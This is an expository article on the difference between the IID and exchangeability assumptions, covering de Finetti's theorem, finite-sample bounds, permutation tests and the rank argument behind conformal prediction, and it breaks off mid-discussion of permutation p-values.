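# IID and exchangeability in machine learning: what each assumption guarantees from finite data

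## What do the IID and exchangeability assumptions say?

Observations are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. They are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable. Every IID sequence is exchangeable, but many exchangeable sequences are not IID. Exchangeability is therefore the weaker assumption, and a theorem that needs only exchangeability applies to more kinds of data.

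Jacob Bernoulli used the IID assumption to state the law of large numbers, the first limit theorem in probability. Leibniz objected in letters to Bernoulli that the world is in constant flux, so causes, and therefore probabilities, change. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, recounts this exchange and calls IID the most standard assumption in machine learning today. He also quotes the statistician Philip Dawid, who estimates that 97% of statistics and machine learning assumes "a bag of exchangeable goodies" and finds this limiting. Bruno de Finetti first studied exchangeability as a statistical tool in 1929, according to Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, though some historians trace it to philosophical work in logic from 1924.

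### The definitions in symbols

Write $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ for the observations. One observation may be a number, a coin toss or, as usual in machine learning, a pair made of an input and its label. The observations are IID if there is a single distribution $Q$ such that

$$P(Z_1\in A_1,\ \dots,\ Z_n\in A_n)=Q(A_1)\,Q(A_2)\cdots Q(A_n)$$

for all sets $A_1,\dots,A_n$ of possible values. The product form is independence, and the same $Q$ in every factor is identical distribution. Nothing in the formula restricts $Q$ itself, and nobody has to know what it is.

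The observations are exchangeable if, for every permutation $\sigma$ of the numbers $1,\dots,n$,

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\ \overset{d}{=}\ (Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)}),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same joint distribution as". An infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first $n$ members are, for every $n$. For coin tosses this means that HHHTTT and HTHTHT must have the same probability. The condition is about probabilities before the tosses, so seeing HHHTTT does not by itself contradict it.

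IID implies exchangeability because permuting the observations only reorders the factors $Q(A_i)$ in their joint probability, which leaves the product unchanged. Exchangeability, in turn, implies that the observations are identically distributed. Swapping $Z_1$ with $Z_i$ doesn't change the joint distribution, so $Z_i$ must have the same distribution as $Z_1$. The same argument applied to two positions shows that every pair of observations has the same joint distribution. If today's value is correlated with tomorrow's, it must therefore be correlated just as strongly with the value a thousand days from now, so exchangeability rules out dependence that fades with time. However, exchangeability does not imply independence, as an example with two coins shows.

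### Two coins and an urn

Someone has two coins. One lands heads with probability 0.2, the other with probability 0.8. They pick one at random, each with probability one half, do not reveal which, and toss it over and over. The chance of heads on the first toss is

$$\tfrac12(0.2)+\tfrac12(0.8)=0.5,$$

and it is the same for any other toss considered alone. The chance that the first two tosses both land heads is $\tfrac12(0.2^2)+\tfrac12(0.8^2)=0.34$. Independent tosses would give 0.25. So after one head the chance of another is $0.34/0.5=0.68$.

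Bayes's rule explains the jump. One head raises the probability that the tosser holds the 0.8 coin from 0.5 to 0.8, and $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. In general, after $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are $4^{2h-n}$ to 1, which makes the chance that the next toss lands heads

$$\frac{0.8\cdot 4^{2h-n}+0.2}{4^{2h-n}+1}.$$

Suppose one of two coins is picked with equal probability and tossed repeatedly, without our knowing which it is. One coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The probability that the next toss is heads starts at 0.5, but it is 0.79 after three heads in a row and 0.5 after one head and one tail. The tosses are therefore not independent. They are exchangeable, because any particular sequence of $n$ tosses with $h$ heads has probability $\tfrac12(0.8^h\,0.2^{n-h})+\tfrac12(0.2^h\,0.8^{n-h})$, whatever the order.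 Cosma Shalizi works through the same calculation for coins of 0.25 and 0.75 in the notebook *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012).

The tosses are IID given the coin, and they are dependent only because we don't know which coin it is. *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (2026) states that under strict independence the past carries no information about the future, and that exchangeability makes learning possible. This is clear when $Q$ is known, since someone who knows the coin is the 0.8 one learns nothing about later tosses from earlier ones. Machine learning can still learn from IID data because $Q$ is unknown. A frequentist treats $Q$ as fixed and estimates it from the data. A Bayesian gives $Q$ a probability distribution, so for the Bayesian the data are exchangeable but not IID, like the tosses of the unidentified coin.

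Exchangeable draws can also be negatively dependent, as when balls are drawn without replacement from an urn with five red and five blue balls. The first ball is red with probability 0.5. If it is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so the probability of a second red falls to $4/9$, about 0.44. The draws are still exchangeable because the order of the colors doesn't affect a sequence's probability. Red-then-blue and blue-then-red both have probability $\tfrac{5}{10}\cdot\tfrac{5}{9}$, and rearranging a longer sequence only reorders the numerators in the product.

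With red standing for heads, here are the two examples next to two tosses of an ordinary fair coin:

| | HH | HT | TH | TT | Heads after one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin (IID) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Coin picked from 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Urn with five of each colour | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

In all three rows, each observation on its own has probability 1/2 of being heads, and HT is as probable as TH, which is all that exchangeability means for two such observations. The rows differ only in how the observations depend on each other. The correlation between two observations is 0 for the fair coin, 0.36 for the unidentified coin and $-1/9$ for the urn.

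A sequence is infinitely exchangeable if it could be continued without end and stay exchangeable. It is finitely exchangeable if the property holds for a fixed number of observations, whether or not the sequence can be extended. The coin tosses are infinitely exchangeable, but the ten draws from the urn are only finitely exchangeable, because the urn is then empty. O'Neill (2009), in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect*, shows that values from an infinitely exchangeable sequence are never negatively correlated. The result does not apply to the urn draws, which are negatively correlated.

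### The order is a random shuffle

An equivalent description of exchangeability is often more useful for proofs. Shafer and Vovk (2007) illustrate it with a story in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*. Joe observes $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$, writes each value on a tile, puts the tiles in a bag and shakes it. Bill looks inside and sees all the values but not the order in which Joe observed them. The observations are exchangeable if and only if Bill's probabilities for that order are the same as those of drawing the tiles blindly, one at a time.

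Suppose the bag holds 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7. These values have $5!/(2!\,2!)=30$ distinguishable orders, and Bill must give each order probability $1/30$. The probability that the last observation was a 4 is $2/5$, since two of the five tiles show a 4.

One can think of any exchangeable data set as the result of filling a bag with values by some rule, then shuffling them. Exchangeability requires the shuffle to make every order equally likely, but it allows any rule for filling the bag. IID also requires the bag's contents to be distributed like $n$ independent draws from one distribution. As Vovk (2025) points out in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, anyone can therefore make a data set exchangeable by permuting it at random, but the result may still be very far from IID.

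If $n$ exchangeable numbers are all different, the last is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability exactly $k/n$. With ties, the probability that it is no larger than the $k$-th smallest value is at least $k/n$. Both results hold for every exchangeable distribution, whatever its shape or spread. Conformal prediction, a method for putting valid error margins around the output of any model, relies on them.

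### De Finetti's theorem

Picking a distribution at random and then drawing IID observations from it always gives an exchangeable sequence. The two coins are one instance. De Finetti's theorem is the converse: for infinite sequences there is no other way to get one. In the form that Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences*, state, if $R$ is the joint distribution of an infinite exchangeable sequence, then there is exactly one probability distribution $\mu$ over the possible $Q$'s for which

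$$R=\int Q^{\infty}\,\mu(dQ).$$

Here $Q^{\infty}$ is the distribution of an infinite sequence of IID draws from $Q$, and the integral is a weighted average, or mixture, of these distributions. We can sample from the mixture by drawing $Q$ once from $\mu$ and then drawing $Z_1,Z_2,\dots$ independently from that $Q$. Each IID distribution in the mixture is a *component*, and each data sequence comes from a single component.

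For the two coins, $\mu$ puts weight one half on each of two components, the 0.2 coin and the 0.8 coin. The tosses are independent given the component, so their positive correlation comes only from the variation in the heads probability between components. The covariance between any two tosses therefore equals the variance of that probability. The probability is always 0.3 away from its mean of 0.5, so its variance is $0.3^2=0.09$, which matches the covariance computed directly, $0.34-0.5^2=0.09$. A variance cannot be negative, so the covariance cannot be either, which is O'Neill's result.

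The two-coin sequence was built as a mixture, but the theorem also applies to sequences that weren't, such as draws from Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. After each random draw, the ball is put back with another of the same colour, and the process repeats forever. Each draw changes the urn, and no coin is ever chosen. Still, red-then-blue and blue-then-red both have probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16$, and the whole sequence is exchangeable. By the theorem, the draws must then behave like tosses of a coin whose heads probability $p$ is chosen at random, in this case uniformly between 0 and 1. For example, two reds in a row have probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac13$ in the urn, and two heads have probability $\int_0^1 p^2\,dp=\tfrac13$ for the coin.

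The shuffled bag gives a rough idea of why the theorem is true. The first few members of an infinite exchangeable sequence are like random draws, without replacement, from a bag that holds the first million members, or the first billion. Taking a few tiles from such a bag hardly changes its contents. One red draw lowers the chance of another from 0.5 to 0.444 in a half-red urn of ten balls, but only to 0.4995 in a half-red urn of a thousand. In the limit, the draws are independent given the bag's make-up, which remains random and corresponds to $Q$. The argument needs an infinite sequence, and the theorem can fail for finite ones.

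De Finetti proved the result for sequences of zeros and ones in 1929 and for real numbers in 1937. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended it in 1955 to far more general spaces. It fails in some artificial spaces but holds for numbers, vectors and practically any type of data used in applications.

Barber and colleagues add that the effect of the component can be seen in the data. Once $Q$ is drawn, the observed frequencies converge to the probabilities under $Q$ by the law of large numbers. As the unidentified coin is tossed repeatedly, the share of heads approaches 0.2 or 0.8, even though the probability of heads was 0.5 before the first toss.

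### Kinds of guarantee

A finite-sample guarantee is a probability statement that holds exactly at the actual sample size, not only in the limit of infinite data. The meaning of "right with probability 95%" in such a statement depends on what the probability is taken over.

For example, in 1900 students of Emanuel Czuber drew balls from an urn with six balls numbered 1 to 6, putting each ball back, and counted how many times ball 1 came up in every hundred draws. Such counts are approximately normally distributed. Shafer and Vovk take the first 19 counts and apply a formula that R. A. Fisher discussed in 1935 for predicting the next value from a normal distribution. The 95% prediction interval for the twentieth count is 10 to 23, and the actual count was 16.

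The usual reading of the 95% is an average over all draws. Let $D$ be the training data, $C$ the prediction set computed from them (here the interval from 10 to 23) and $Y$ the value to predict. *Marginal coverage* at level $1-\alpha$ means

$$P(Y\in C)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

where the training data and the new value are both still random. The number belongs to the procedure before anyone has drawn a ball. Shafer and Vovk compare it to a bet: offering 19-to-1 odds is safe at that stage, but once the 19 counts are in, one may want to withdraw the offer. With only two possible labels, a valid 95% method can even return the empty set, which is certainly wrong, or both labels together, which is certainly right.

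Holding the training data fixed gives a different quantity, the *training-conditional coverage* $P(Y\in C\mid D)$. For Czuber's urn one can work it out, because the chance of ball number 1 is exactly $1/6$. A new count falls between 10 and 23 with probability 94.1%. Another 19 counts would have produced another interval and another figure. Marginal coverage controls only the average of these figures. A method that always succeeded after 95% of training sets and always failed after the other 5% would meet the 95% standard, and, as Angelopoulos and colleagues warn, an unlucky batch of training data could then spoil nearly every later prediction. A guarantee with high probability over the training data excludes this, up to a small chance $\delta$:

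$$P\big(\,P(Y\notin C\mid D)\le\alpha\,\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

Someone who trains a model once and uses it for a year has more reason to want this guarantee than one that averages over training sets they will never see.

Finally there is the long run. Predict the next value, observe it, add it to the data, predict again, and let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if prediction number $t$ misses and 0 if it does not. A long-run guarantee bounds the share of misses,

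$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t,$$

by something close to $\alpha$, either as $T$ grows or, in sharper versions, with an explicit margin at each finite $T$. Marginal coverage at every step is not enough to get this, because successive predictions reuse the same data, and their errors might all come together or not at all. For Fisher's intervals Shafer and Vovk prove that hits and misses are independent in spite of the overlap, so about 95% of the predictions in a single long sequence come out right. In general a long-run guarantee gives no assurance about any particular prediction, and a method can satisfy it while making all its mistakes in one bad month.

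## How far apart are the two assumptions?

For infinite sequences, any statistical test that rejects one assumption also rejects the other. For a fixed number of observations, the two assumptions can be very far apart. With only seven observations, an event can be certain under some exchangeable distribution but have a probability below 1% under every IID distribution. The gap depends on how many different values an observation can take and on whether the sequence could be extended and stay exchangeable.

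### Infinite sequences

The simplest way to test a hypothesis is to choose, before seeing the data, an event that is improbable under the hypothesis, and to reject the hypothesis if the event happens. A test of IID at the 1% level needs an event $A$ with probability at most 0.01 under every IID distribution, while a test of exchangeability at the same level needs that bound to hold under every exchangeable distribution. The second requirement looks harder to satisfy because there are many more exchangeable distributions than IID ones.

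Vovk shows that for infinite sequences it is no harder at all. Suppose $Q^\infty(A)\le\varepsilon$ for every $Q$, and let $R$ be any exchangeable distribution. By de Finetti's theorem $R$ is a mixture of IID distributions, so

$$R(A)=\int Q^\infty(A)\,\mu(dQ)\ \le\ \int \varepsilon\,\mu(dQ)=\varepsilon .$$

An average of numbers that are all at most $\varepsilon$ is also at most $\varepsilon$, so every valid test of IID is a valid test of exchangeability at the same level. The converse holds because IID distributions are exchangeable. The same argument works for more refined tests, such as those that report a p-value.

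For example, let $A$ be the event that the first 1,000 tosses of a coin give exactly 500 heads. If the coin lands heads with probability $p$, then $A$ has probability $\binom{1000}{500}p^{500}(1-p)^{500}$. This is largest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it is about 2.52%, and $A$ cannot have a higher probability under any infinitely exchangeable sequence. Under Pólya's urn, where $p$ is uniformly distributed, the probability of $A$ is $1/1001$, or about 0.1%.

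Tosses of the unidentified coin are dependent, but a single sequence doesn't reveal this because it involves only one of the two coins. Discovering that there were two would require several sequences, with a fresh choice of coin for each. Vovk finds it "intuitively compelling" that assuming a family of distributions amounts to assuming the family together with all its mixtures, though he mentions a reviewer who did not share the intuition. The argument requires $Q$ to be unknown. A test using tosses of the unidentified coin would soon reject the narrower hypothesis that the tosses are IID *and* the coin is fair.

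### A fixed number of observations

Now suppose the number of observations is fixed at $N$. If you shuffle cards numbered 1 to $N$ and turn them over one at a time, the numbers are exchangeable, and each number from 1 to $N$ is certain to appear exactly once.

How probable can an IID distribution make the same event? Let $Q$ give the value $i$ probability $q_i$. Each ordering of 1 to $N$ then has probability $q_1q_2\cdots q_N$, and there are $N!$ orderings, so the event has probability $N!\,q_1q_2\cdots q_N$. Since the $q_i$ add up to at most 1, their product is largest when each equals $1/N$. The highest possible probability under IID is therefore

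$$\frac{N!}{N^N}\ \approx\ \sqrt{2\pi N}\,e^{-N}.$$

At $N=7$ this probability is $5040/823543$, or about 0.6%. A statistician who named the event in advance and then saw 3, 1, 7, 5, 2, 6, 4 could reject IID at the 1% level but would have no evidence against exchangeability. Each further observation divides the probability by roughly $e \approx 2.7$. Vovk notes that from $N=18$ it is below the "5 sigma" level, roughly one in three million, that particle physicists use for announcing discoveries.

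Under IID, it is improbable that $N$ draws will hit every value on a list of $N$ values, written down beforehand, exactly once. Observations all being different is not in itself evidence against IID, because IID draws from a continuous distribution, such as exact heights, are all different with probability 1.

### Why the gap cannot be larger

One might look for an even more lopsided event, but Vovk proves that there is none. For any event $A$ about $N$ observations,

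$$\max_{R}R(A)\ \le\ \frac{N^N}{N!}\ \max_{Q}Q^N(A),$$

where $R$ ranges over the exchangeable distributions and $Q^N$ is the distribution of $N$ IID draws from $Q$. (Strictly, each maximum is a least upper bound.) A short way to see it uses a step that Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) take in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*.

Suppose some exchangeable distribution gives $A$ probability $a$. Exchangeable data amount to a shuffled bag of $N$ tiles, so $a$ is an average over the possible bags, and at least one bag must give $A$ a probability of at least $a$ when shuffled. If we instead draw from this bag $N$ times, putting the tile back each time, the draws are IID. With probability $N!/N^N$ they pick each tile exactly once, and in that case every order of the tiles is equally likely, just as after a shuffle. The IID draws therefore give $A$ a probability of at least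 $a\cdot N!/N^N$, which is the inequality above, and the numbered cards attain equality.

At $N=7$, the factor $N^N/N!$ is about 163, so an event with probability at most one in a million under every IID distribution has probability at most about 0.00016 under any exchangeable distribution. At $N=20$, the factor is about 43 million, so the inequality gives a useful bound only for events that are much less likely under every IID distribution.

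### When only a few values are possible

The example with numbered cards needs at least $N$ possible values. With fewer, some cards in the bag share a value, so draws with replacement can reproduce the bag's contents even if they pick one card twice and miss another with the same value. IID draws then match a given bag more often, so the gap is smaller.

Suppose an observation can take $K$ values and the bag holds $n_1,\dots,n_K$ tiles of each, with $n_1+\dots+n_K=N$. The IID distribution most likely to reproduce these counts gives value $k$ the probability $n_k/N$, and it succeeds with probability

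$$\frac{N!}{n_1!\cdots n_K!}\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\frac{n_k}{N}\Big)^{n_k}.$$

Vovk shows that this probability is smallest when the counts are as equal as possible. For fixed $K$, it then shrinks like $N^{-(K-1)/2}$, so the gap between the assumptions grows only like $N^{(K-1)/2}$, whereas it grew exponentially for the numbered cards. The exponent depends on $K-1$ because the $K$ counts must add up to $N$, which leaves $K-1$ of them free to vary. In IID data, each count typically differs from its expected value by something like $\sqrt N$, so the chance that it equals that value exactly is of the order of $1/\sqrt N$. The chance that all $K-1$ free counts do so is therefore of the order of $N^{-(K-1)/2}$.

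For coin tosses, $K=2$, and the extreme event is exactly half heads. Put 500 heads and 500 tails in a bag and shuffle, and 500 heads in 1,000 "tosses" is certain, while no IID distribution gives it more than 2.52%. The table shows the highest probability that IID allows for such events, each of which can be certain under exchangeability:

| Observations | Two values, equally often | Ten values, equally often | The numbers 1 to N, once each |
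|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.6% | 0.036% | 0.036% |
| 100 | 8.0% | $2.4\times10^{-8}$ | $9.3\times10^{-43}$ |
| 1,000 | 2.52% | $8.0\times10^{-13}$ | $4.0\times10^{-433}$ |

The gap can be very large even with ten values. For example, if someone collects exactly 100 pictures of each of ten animals and shuffles them, the labels are exchangeable, but IID sampling would be very unlikely to produce such exactly equal counts. Vovk considers large $K$ more relevant in practice, since the objects that classifiers label are usually complex even when there are few labels. He also finds that the gap has only a limited effect on conformal prediction, because it matters mainly for data that would look strange under IID.

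### Kolmogorov, Martin-Löf and Bernoulli sequences

Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its axioms in 1933, faced this question while trying to explain how the axioms connect with reality. Like Richard von Mises, he wanted to explain probabilities as frequencies in repeated trials, but von Mises's theory was about infinite sequences. Kolmogorov held that such sequences do not exist in the world and have no place in a discussion of applications. In 1983 he even objected to a journal he edited publishing a paper on infinite random sequences that his student Vladimir Uspensky had co-written.

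Kolmogorov therefore needed to define when a finite sequence of zeros and ones looks like the result of independent trials with a constant probability. He published a first attempt in 1963 and a much better one in 1968, although Per Martin-Löf had already published the details of the improved version in 1966. They called such sequences *Bernoulli sequences*. In Kolmogorov's version, a sequence of length $N$ with $k$ ones is Bernoulli if it has no description much shorter than the one needed to pick it out from all sequences with the same $N$ and $k$. The sequence 10 repeated 300 times fails because "repeat 10 300 times" is a much shorter description.

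The definition restricts the order of the zeros and ones but allows any number of ones, $k$. A well-shuffled sequence of 1,000 terms with exactly 500 ones satisfies it, though that exact count is improbable under IID. Vovk points out that Kolmogorov and Martin-Löf explained their idea informally in terms of IID trials, but their definition formalizes exchangeability.

Vovk showed that, roughly, a sequence looks IID if and only if it looks exchangeable and the bag of its values (the values without their order) looks as if it came from IID draws. For zeros and ones, the bag is determined by $k$, the number of ones. Vovk measured evidence against each assumption in bits, where $b$ bits correspond to a p-value of $2^{-b}$, and found that for binary sequences of length $N$ the two measures differ by at most about $\tfrac12\log_2N$ bits. For 1,000 tosses this bound is about 5 bits, close to the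 5.3 bits that correspond to 2.52%. For the numbers 1 to 1,000 in some order, the difference is about 1,436 bits.

Kolmogorov did not worry about terms of the size of $\log N$ and said that "we should not be afraid of logarithms". By that standard the two assumptions nearly coincide for coin tosses, but the difference matters in ordinary statistics, where 2.52% is significant at the usual 5% level. These bit counts also hold only up to an additive constant that depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Kolmogorov guessed that this constant would be in the hundreds of bits, and even 100 bits change a p-value by a factor of $2^{100}$. Vovk's inequalities with $N^N/N!$ have no unspecified constants, so they can be used on actual data.

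Kolmogorov had written that he was treating Bernoulli sequences "approximately" in this way. Vovk took the word to mean that Kolmogorov was ignoring the logarithmic difference between exchangeability and IID. Kolmogorov told him he had not meant that, but did not explain further.

### Why de Finetti's theorem fails for finite sequences

If every exchangeable distribution of $N$ observations were a mixture of IID ones, the argument for infinite sequences would apply and there would be no gap. The theorem must therefore fail at fixed $N$, and it fails already at $N=2$. Draw both balls from an urn that holds one red and one blue. Red-then-blue and blue-then-red each have probability $\tfrac12$, so the draws are exchangeable. If they were a mixture of coins with heads probability $p$, then

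$$\int p^2\,\mu(dp)=P(\text{two reds})=0\quad\text{and}\quad\int(1-p)^2\,\mu(dp)=P(\text{two blues})=0.$$

The first equation forces $p$ to be 0 with certainty and the second forces it to be 1.

Persi Diaconis explained the failure geometrically in *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability* (1977). For two tosses, an exchangeable distribution is determined by $x=P(HH)$ and $y=P(TT)$, because HT and TH share the remaining probability equally. Plotted as points $(x,y)$, the exchangeable distributions fill a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The IID distributions are the points $(p^2,(1-p)^2)$, where $p$ is the probability of heads, and they form the curve $\sqrt x+\sqrt y=1$. Mixtures of IID distributions are weighted averages of points on this curve, and they fill the region of the triangle where $\sqrt x+\sqrt y\ge1$. The remaining third of the triangle, near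 $(0,0)$, contains the exchangeable distributions that are not mixtures.

For two tosses of a fair coin, the square roots of the probabilities of two heads and two tails add up to exactly 1. For a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, they add up to 1.17. For two draws without replacement from the urn with five balls of each colour, the corresponding sum is 0.94. No mixture of coins can reproduce these draws, because every mixture gives a sum of at least 1. The urn with one ball of each colour is at the corner, where both probabilities are 0, because its two draws never match.

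The formula holds again for finite sequences if $\mu$ can take negative values. For the two-ball urn, a fair coin gets weight 2, and a two-headed and a two-tailed coin get weight $-\tfrac12$ each. The probability of two heads is then $2\cdot\tfrac14-\tfrac12=0$, as it should be. But $-\tfrac12$ can't be the probability of picking a coin, and an average with negative weights can exceed all the numbers it averages, so the argument about tests no longer works. Vovk regards this version as a mathematical curiosity.

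### Sequences that can be extended

A more useful result applies when the observations are the start of a longer exchangeable sequence. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and David Freedman showed that the first $k$ of $n$ exchangeable observations are close to a mixture of IID sequences if $k$ is small enough compared with $n$. They measured closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event.

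The proof compares two ways of drawing from a bag. Put all $n$ values on tiles. Given the contents of the bag, the first $k$ observations are $k$ draws without replacement. Now draw $k$ tiles *with* replacement from the same bag instead. Given the bag these draws are IID, so over all possible bags they form a mixture of IID sequences. If they never pick the same tile twice, they have exactly the same distribution as draws without replacement. The probabilities of any event can therefore differ by at most the chance of a repeat:

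$$\text{distance}\ \le\ 1-\frac{n!}{(n-k)!\,n^k}\ \le\ \frac{k(k-1)}{2n}.$$

This is the birthday problem. With $n=365$ and $k=23$, the chance of a repeat, here two people sharing a birthday, is just over one half. With $k=n$, the fraction becomes $n!/n^n$, the same number as in the shuffled-card example.

When an observation can take only $c$ different values, Diaconis and Freedman give another bound, $ck/n$, which is tighter for large $k$. *Generalized Symmetric Polynomials and an Approximate De Finetti Representation* (Bobkov, 2005) states both bounds in this form; the original bounds are twice as large because Diaconis and Freedman measure distance on a scale from 0 to 2. Drawing the same tile twice makes little difference when many other tiles look the same. With two colours, for example, the number of reds varies only slightly less without replacement than with it.

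Take the first 10 observations of an exchangeable sequence of 1,000. Whatever kind of data they are, some mixture of IID sequences matches the probability of every event to within 4.4 percentage points. For coin tosses the bound is 2 points. Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2024) improve on this in *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement*. They bound the relative entropy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the data, by

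$$\frac{(c-1)\,k(k-1)}{2(n-1)(n-k+1)}.$$

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the relative entropy. For the ten coin tosses, this bound is about 0.5 points.

With 100 observations out of 10,000, the general bound rises to 39 points, though the sampled fraction is still 1%. Keeping it below 1 point would take a sequence of nearly half a million observations. For the bound to be small for data of any kind, $n$ must be much larger than $k^2$, a condition that *Concentration Inequalities for Exchangeable Tensors and Matrix-valued Data* (2026) also stresses. A better proof cannot remove this condition, because some sequences reach the bound. If the numbers 1 to $n$ are shuffled, the first $k$ are certain to be different, whereas $k$ IID draws, and so mixtures of such draws, are all different with probability at most $n!/((n-k)!\,n^k)$. The distance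 in this example therefore equals the bound. For data with only two possible values, the rate $k/n$ is also the best possible. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) cites Diaconis and Freedman's example of an urn with equally many red and black balls, where the distance grows roughly in proportion to the fraction drawn.

The events that make $k^2$ unavoidable involve all the observations jointly, such as "no two are equal". Bobkov considers only events that set a separate condition on each observation, such as "the first is below 3 and the second is above 5". For these events, the difference is at most $16k/n$, whatever the data. The constant is too large to help with 10 observations out of 1,000, but for 100 out of 10,000 the bound is 16 percentage points instead of 39.

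For particular events, the gap can close much faster than the general bounds suggest. If an exchangeable sequence ends after 1,000 tosses, exactly 500 heads can be certain. If it continues for ten more tosses, the probability of exactly 500 heads in the first 1,000 is at most 24.7%. This is the probability when the tosses are drawn without replacement from a bag of 505 heads and 505 tails, since the last ten draws must then contain exactly five heads. The maximum is 8.3% with 100 extra tosses instead of ten, 3.6% with 1,000, and 2.52% if the sequence never ends, which is also the maximum under IID.

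The gap between IID and exchangeability depends on what one assumes about future observations. A data set of fixed size, shuffled once, involves no assumption about them. But if data arrive one at a time with no set end, and one assumes the sequence stays exchangeable however long it becomes, then de Finetti's theorem applies in full, even though only finitely many observations ever arrive. Martin-Löf's 1966 paper already contains a test that checks exchangeability at every length of a growing sequence. By de Finetti's theorem, it is also a test of IID.

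## Which guarantees need only exchangeability?

Permutation tests and conformal prediction have finite-sample guarantees for all exchangeable data, even when the data are far from IID, like the shuffled cards numbered 1 to $N$. Both methods work because, when exchangeable scores have no ties, the last score is equally likely to have any rank.

### The rank argument

Let $S_1,\dots,S_{n+1}$ be exchangeable scores with no ties. Exactly one position holds the $k$-th smallest score, so the probabilities of holding it add up to 1 across the $n+1$ positions. Swapping two positions leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so these probabilities are equal, and each is $1/(n+1)$. The last score is therefore among the $k$ smallest with probability exactly $k/(n+1)$.

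If ties are possible, at least $k$ positions hold a score no larger than the $k$-th smallest, so the expected number of such positions is at least $k$. This expected number is the sum of $n+1$ equal probabilities, one for each position, so each probability is at least $k/(n+1)$.

The scores don't have to be independent, because expectations can be added even when the variables are dependent. For example, a thermometer with an unknown fixed error might take 20 readings of the same bath, each with a small random error of its own. If the variance of the fixed error is 99 times that of each small error, any two readings have a correlation of 0.99. But the fixed error shifts all the readings equally, so it doesn't affect their ranks, and the last reading is still the highest with probability 1/20.

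### Permutation tests

Suppose a doctor picks three of six patients at random and gives them a drug. Their recovery scores are 7, 9 and 10, and the other three patients score 3, 4 and 6. If the drug has no effect, the random choice split six fixed numbers into two groups. There are 20 ways to choose three patients from six, and only the actual choice gives the treated group a total as high as 26. The p-value is therefore $1/20=0.05$. The calculation is still correct even if the patients belong to one family and their scores are correlated.

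Fisher described tests of this kind in 1935. In general, one chooses a statistic $T$ in advance, such as the total for the treated group, and computes it for every ordering of the data $Z=(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$. Write $Z_\sigma$ for the data reordered by the permutation $\sigma$. The p-value is the fraction of orderings with a value at least as large as the observed one:

$$p=\frac{1}{n!}\,\#\{\sigma:\ T(Z_\sigma)\ge T(Z)\}.$$

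If the data are exchangeable, $P(p\le\tau)\le\tau$ for every $\tau$ between 0 and 1, so a test that rejects exchangeability when $p\le0.05$ has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it wrongly.

To prove this, fix the values in the bag and suppose $m$ of their $n!$ orderings give $p\le\tau$. Among these $m$ orderings, take the one with the smallest $T$. All $m$ have a $T$ at least that large, so its p-value is at least $m/n!$. Its p-value is also at most $\tau$, so $m/n!\le\tau$. Under exchangeability all $n!$ orderings are equally likely, so the probability of $p\le\tau$ given the bag is $m/n!$, which is at most $\tau$. This is true for every bag, so it is also true on average over bags. Independence would restrict how the bag gets filled, but the proof doesn't use that restriction.

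The proof requires every ordering of the data to be compared with the same set of orderings. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, emphasise that the permutations must therefore form a group, meaning that the set contains the permutation that changes nothing, the inverse of each permutation, and the result of applying any two in succession. All $n!$ permutations form a group, but an arbitrary subset may not.

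For example, suppose $x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4$ are exchangeable numbers from a continuous distribution, $T$ is the sum of the first two, and we compare the observed order with two others, $(x_3,x_4,x_1,x_2)$ and $(x_4,x_3,x_2,x_1)$. Both give $T=x_3+x_4$. Half the time $x_1+x_2$ is larger and the "p-value" is $1/3$, so a p-value of at most $1/3$ occurs with probability $1/2$. Adding the missing order $(x_2,x_1,x_4,x_3)$ completes the group, and the p-value in the same case becomes the correct $2/4$. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) explains that the incomplete set fails because anyone who sees the three orders can work out which is the real one, so the three are not equally likely. Including an extra random permutation in the calculation hides the real order and makes the test valid again.

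### Sampled permutations and the "+1"

Twenty observations have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orderings, so in practice people sample $M$ random permutations instead. If $B$ of them give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the valid p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+B}{1+M}.$$

The added 1 counts the observed ordering itself. Given the bag, the observed ordering is uniformly random, and each random permutation turns it into another uniformly random ordering independent of it. The $M+1$ values of $T$ are therefore exchangeable, so by the rank argument the observed value is among the largest $\tau(M+1)$ with probability at most $\tau$.

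The independence in this argument comes from the random-number generator and requires no assumptions about the data. But the $M+1$ statistics are independent only once the bag is fixed, because they are all computed from the same values. Hemerik and Goeman consider an earlier proof incomplete because it treats the permuted data sets as independent simulations.

That proof is due to Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, who show what happens when people leave out the 1 and report $B/M$. If they reject at level $\alpha$, the true rate of false rejections is

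$$\frac{\lfloor M\alpha\rfloor+1}{M+1},$$

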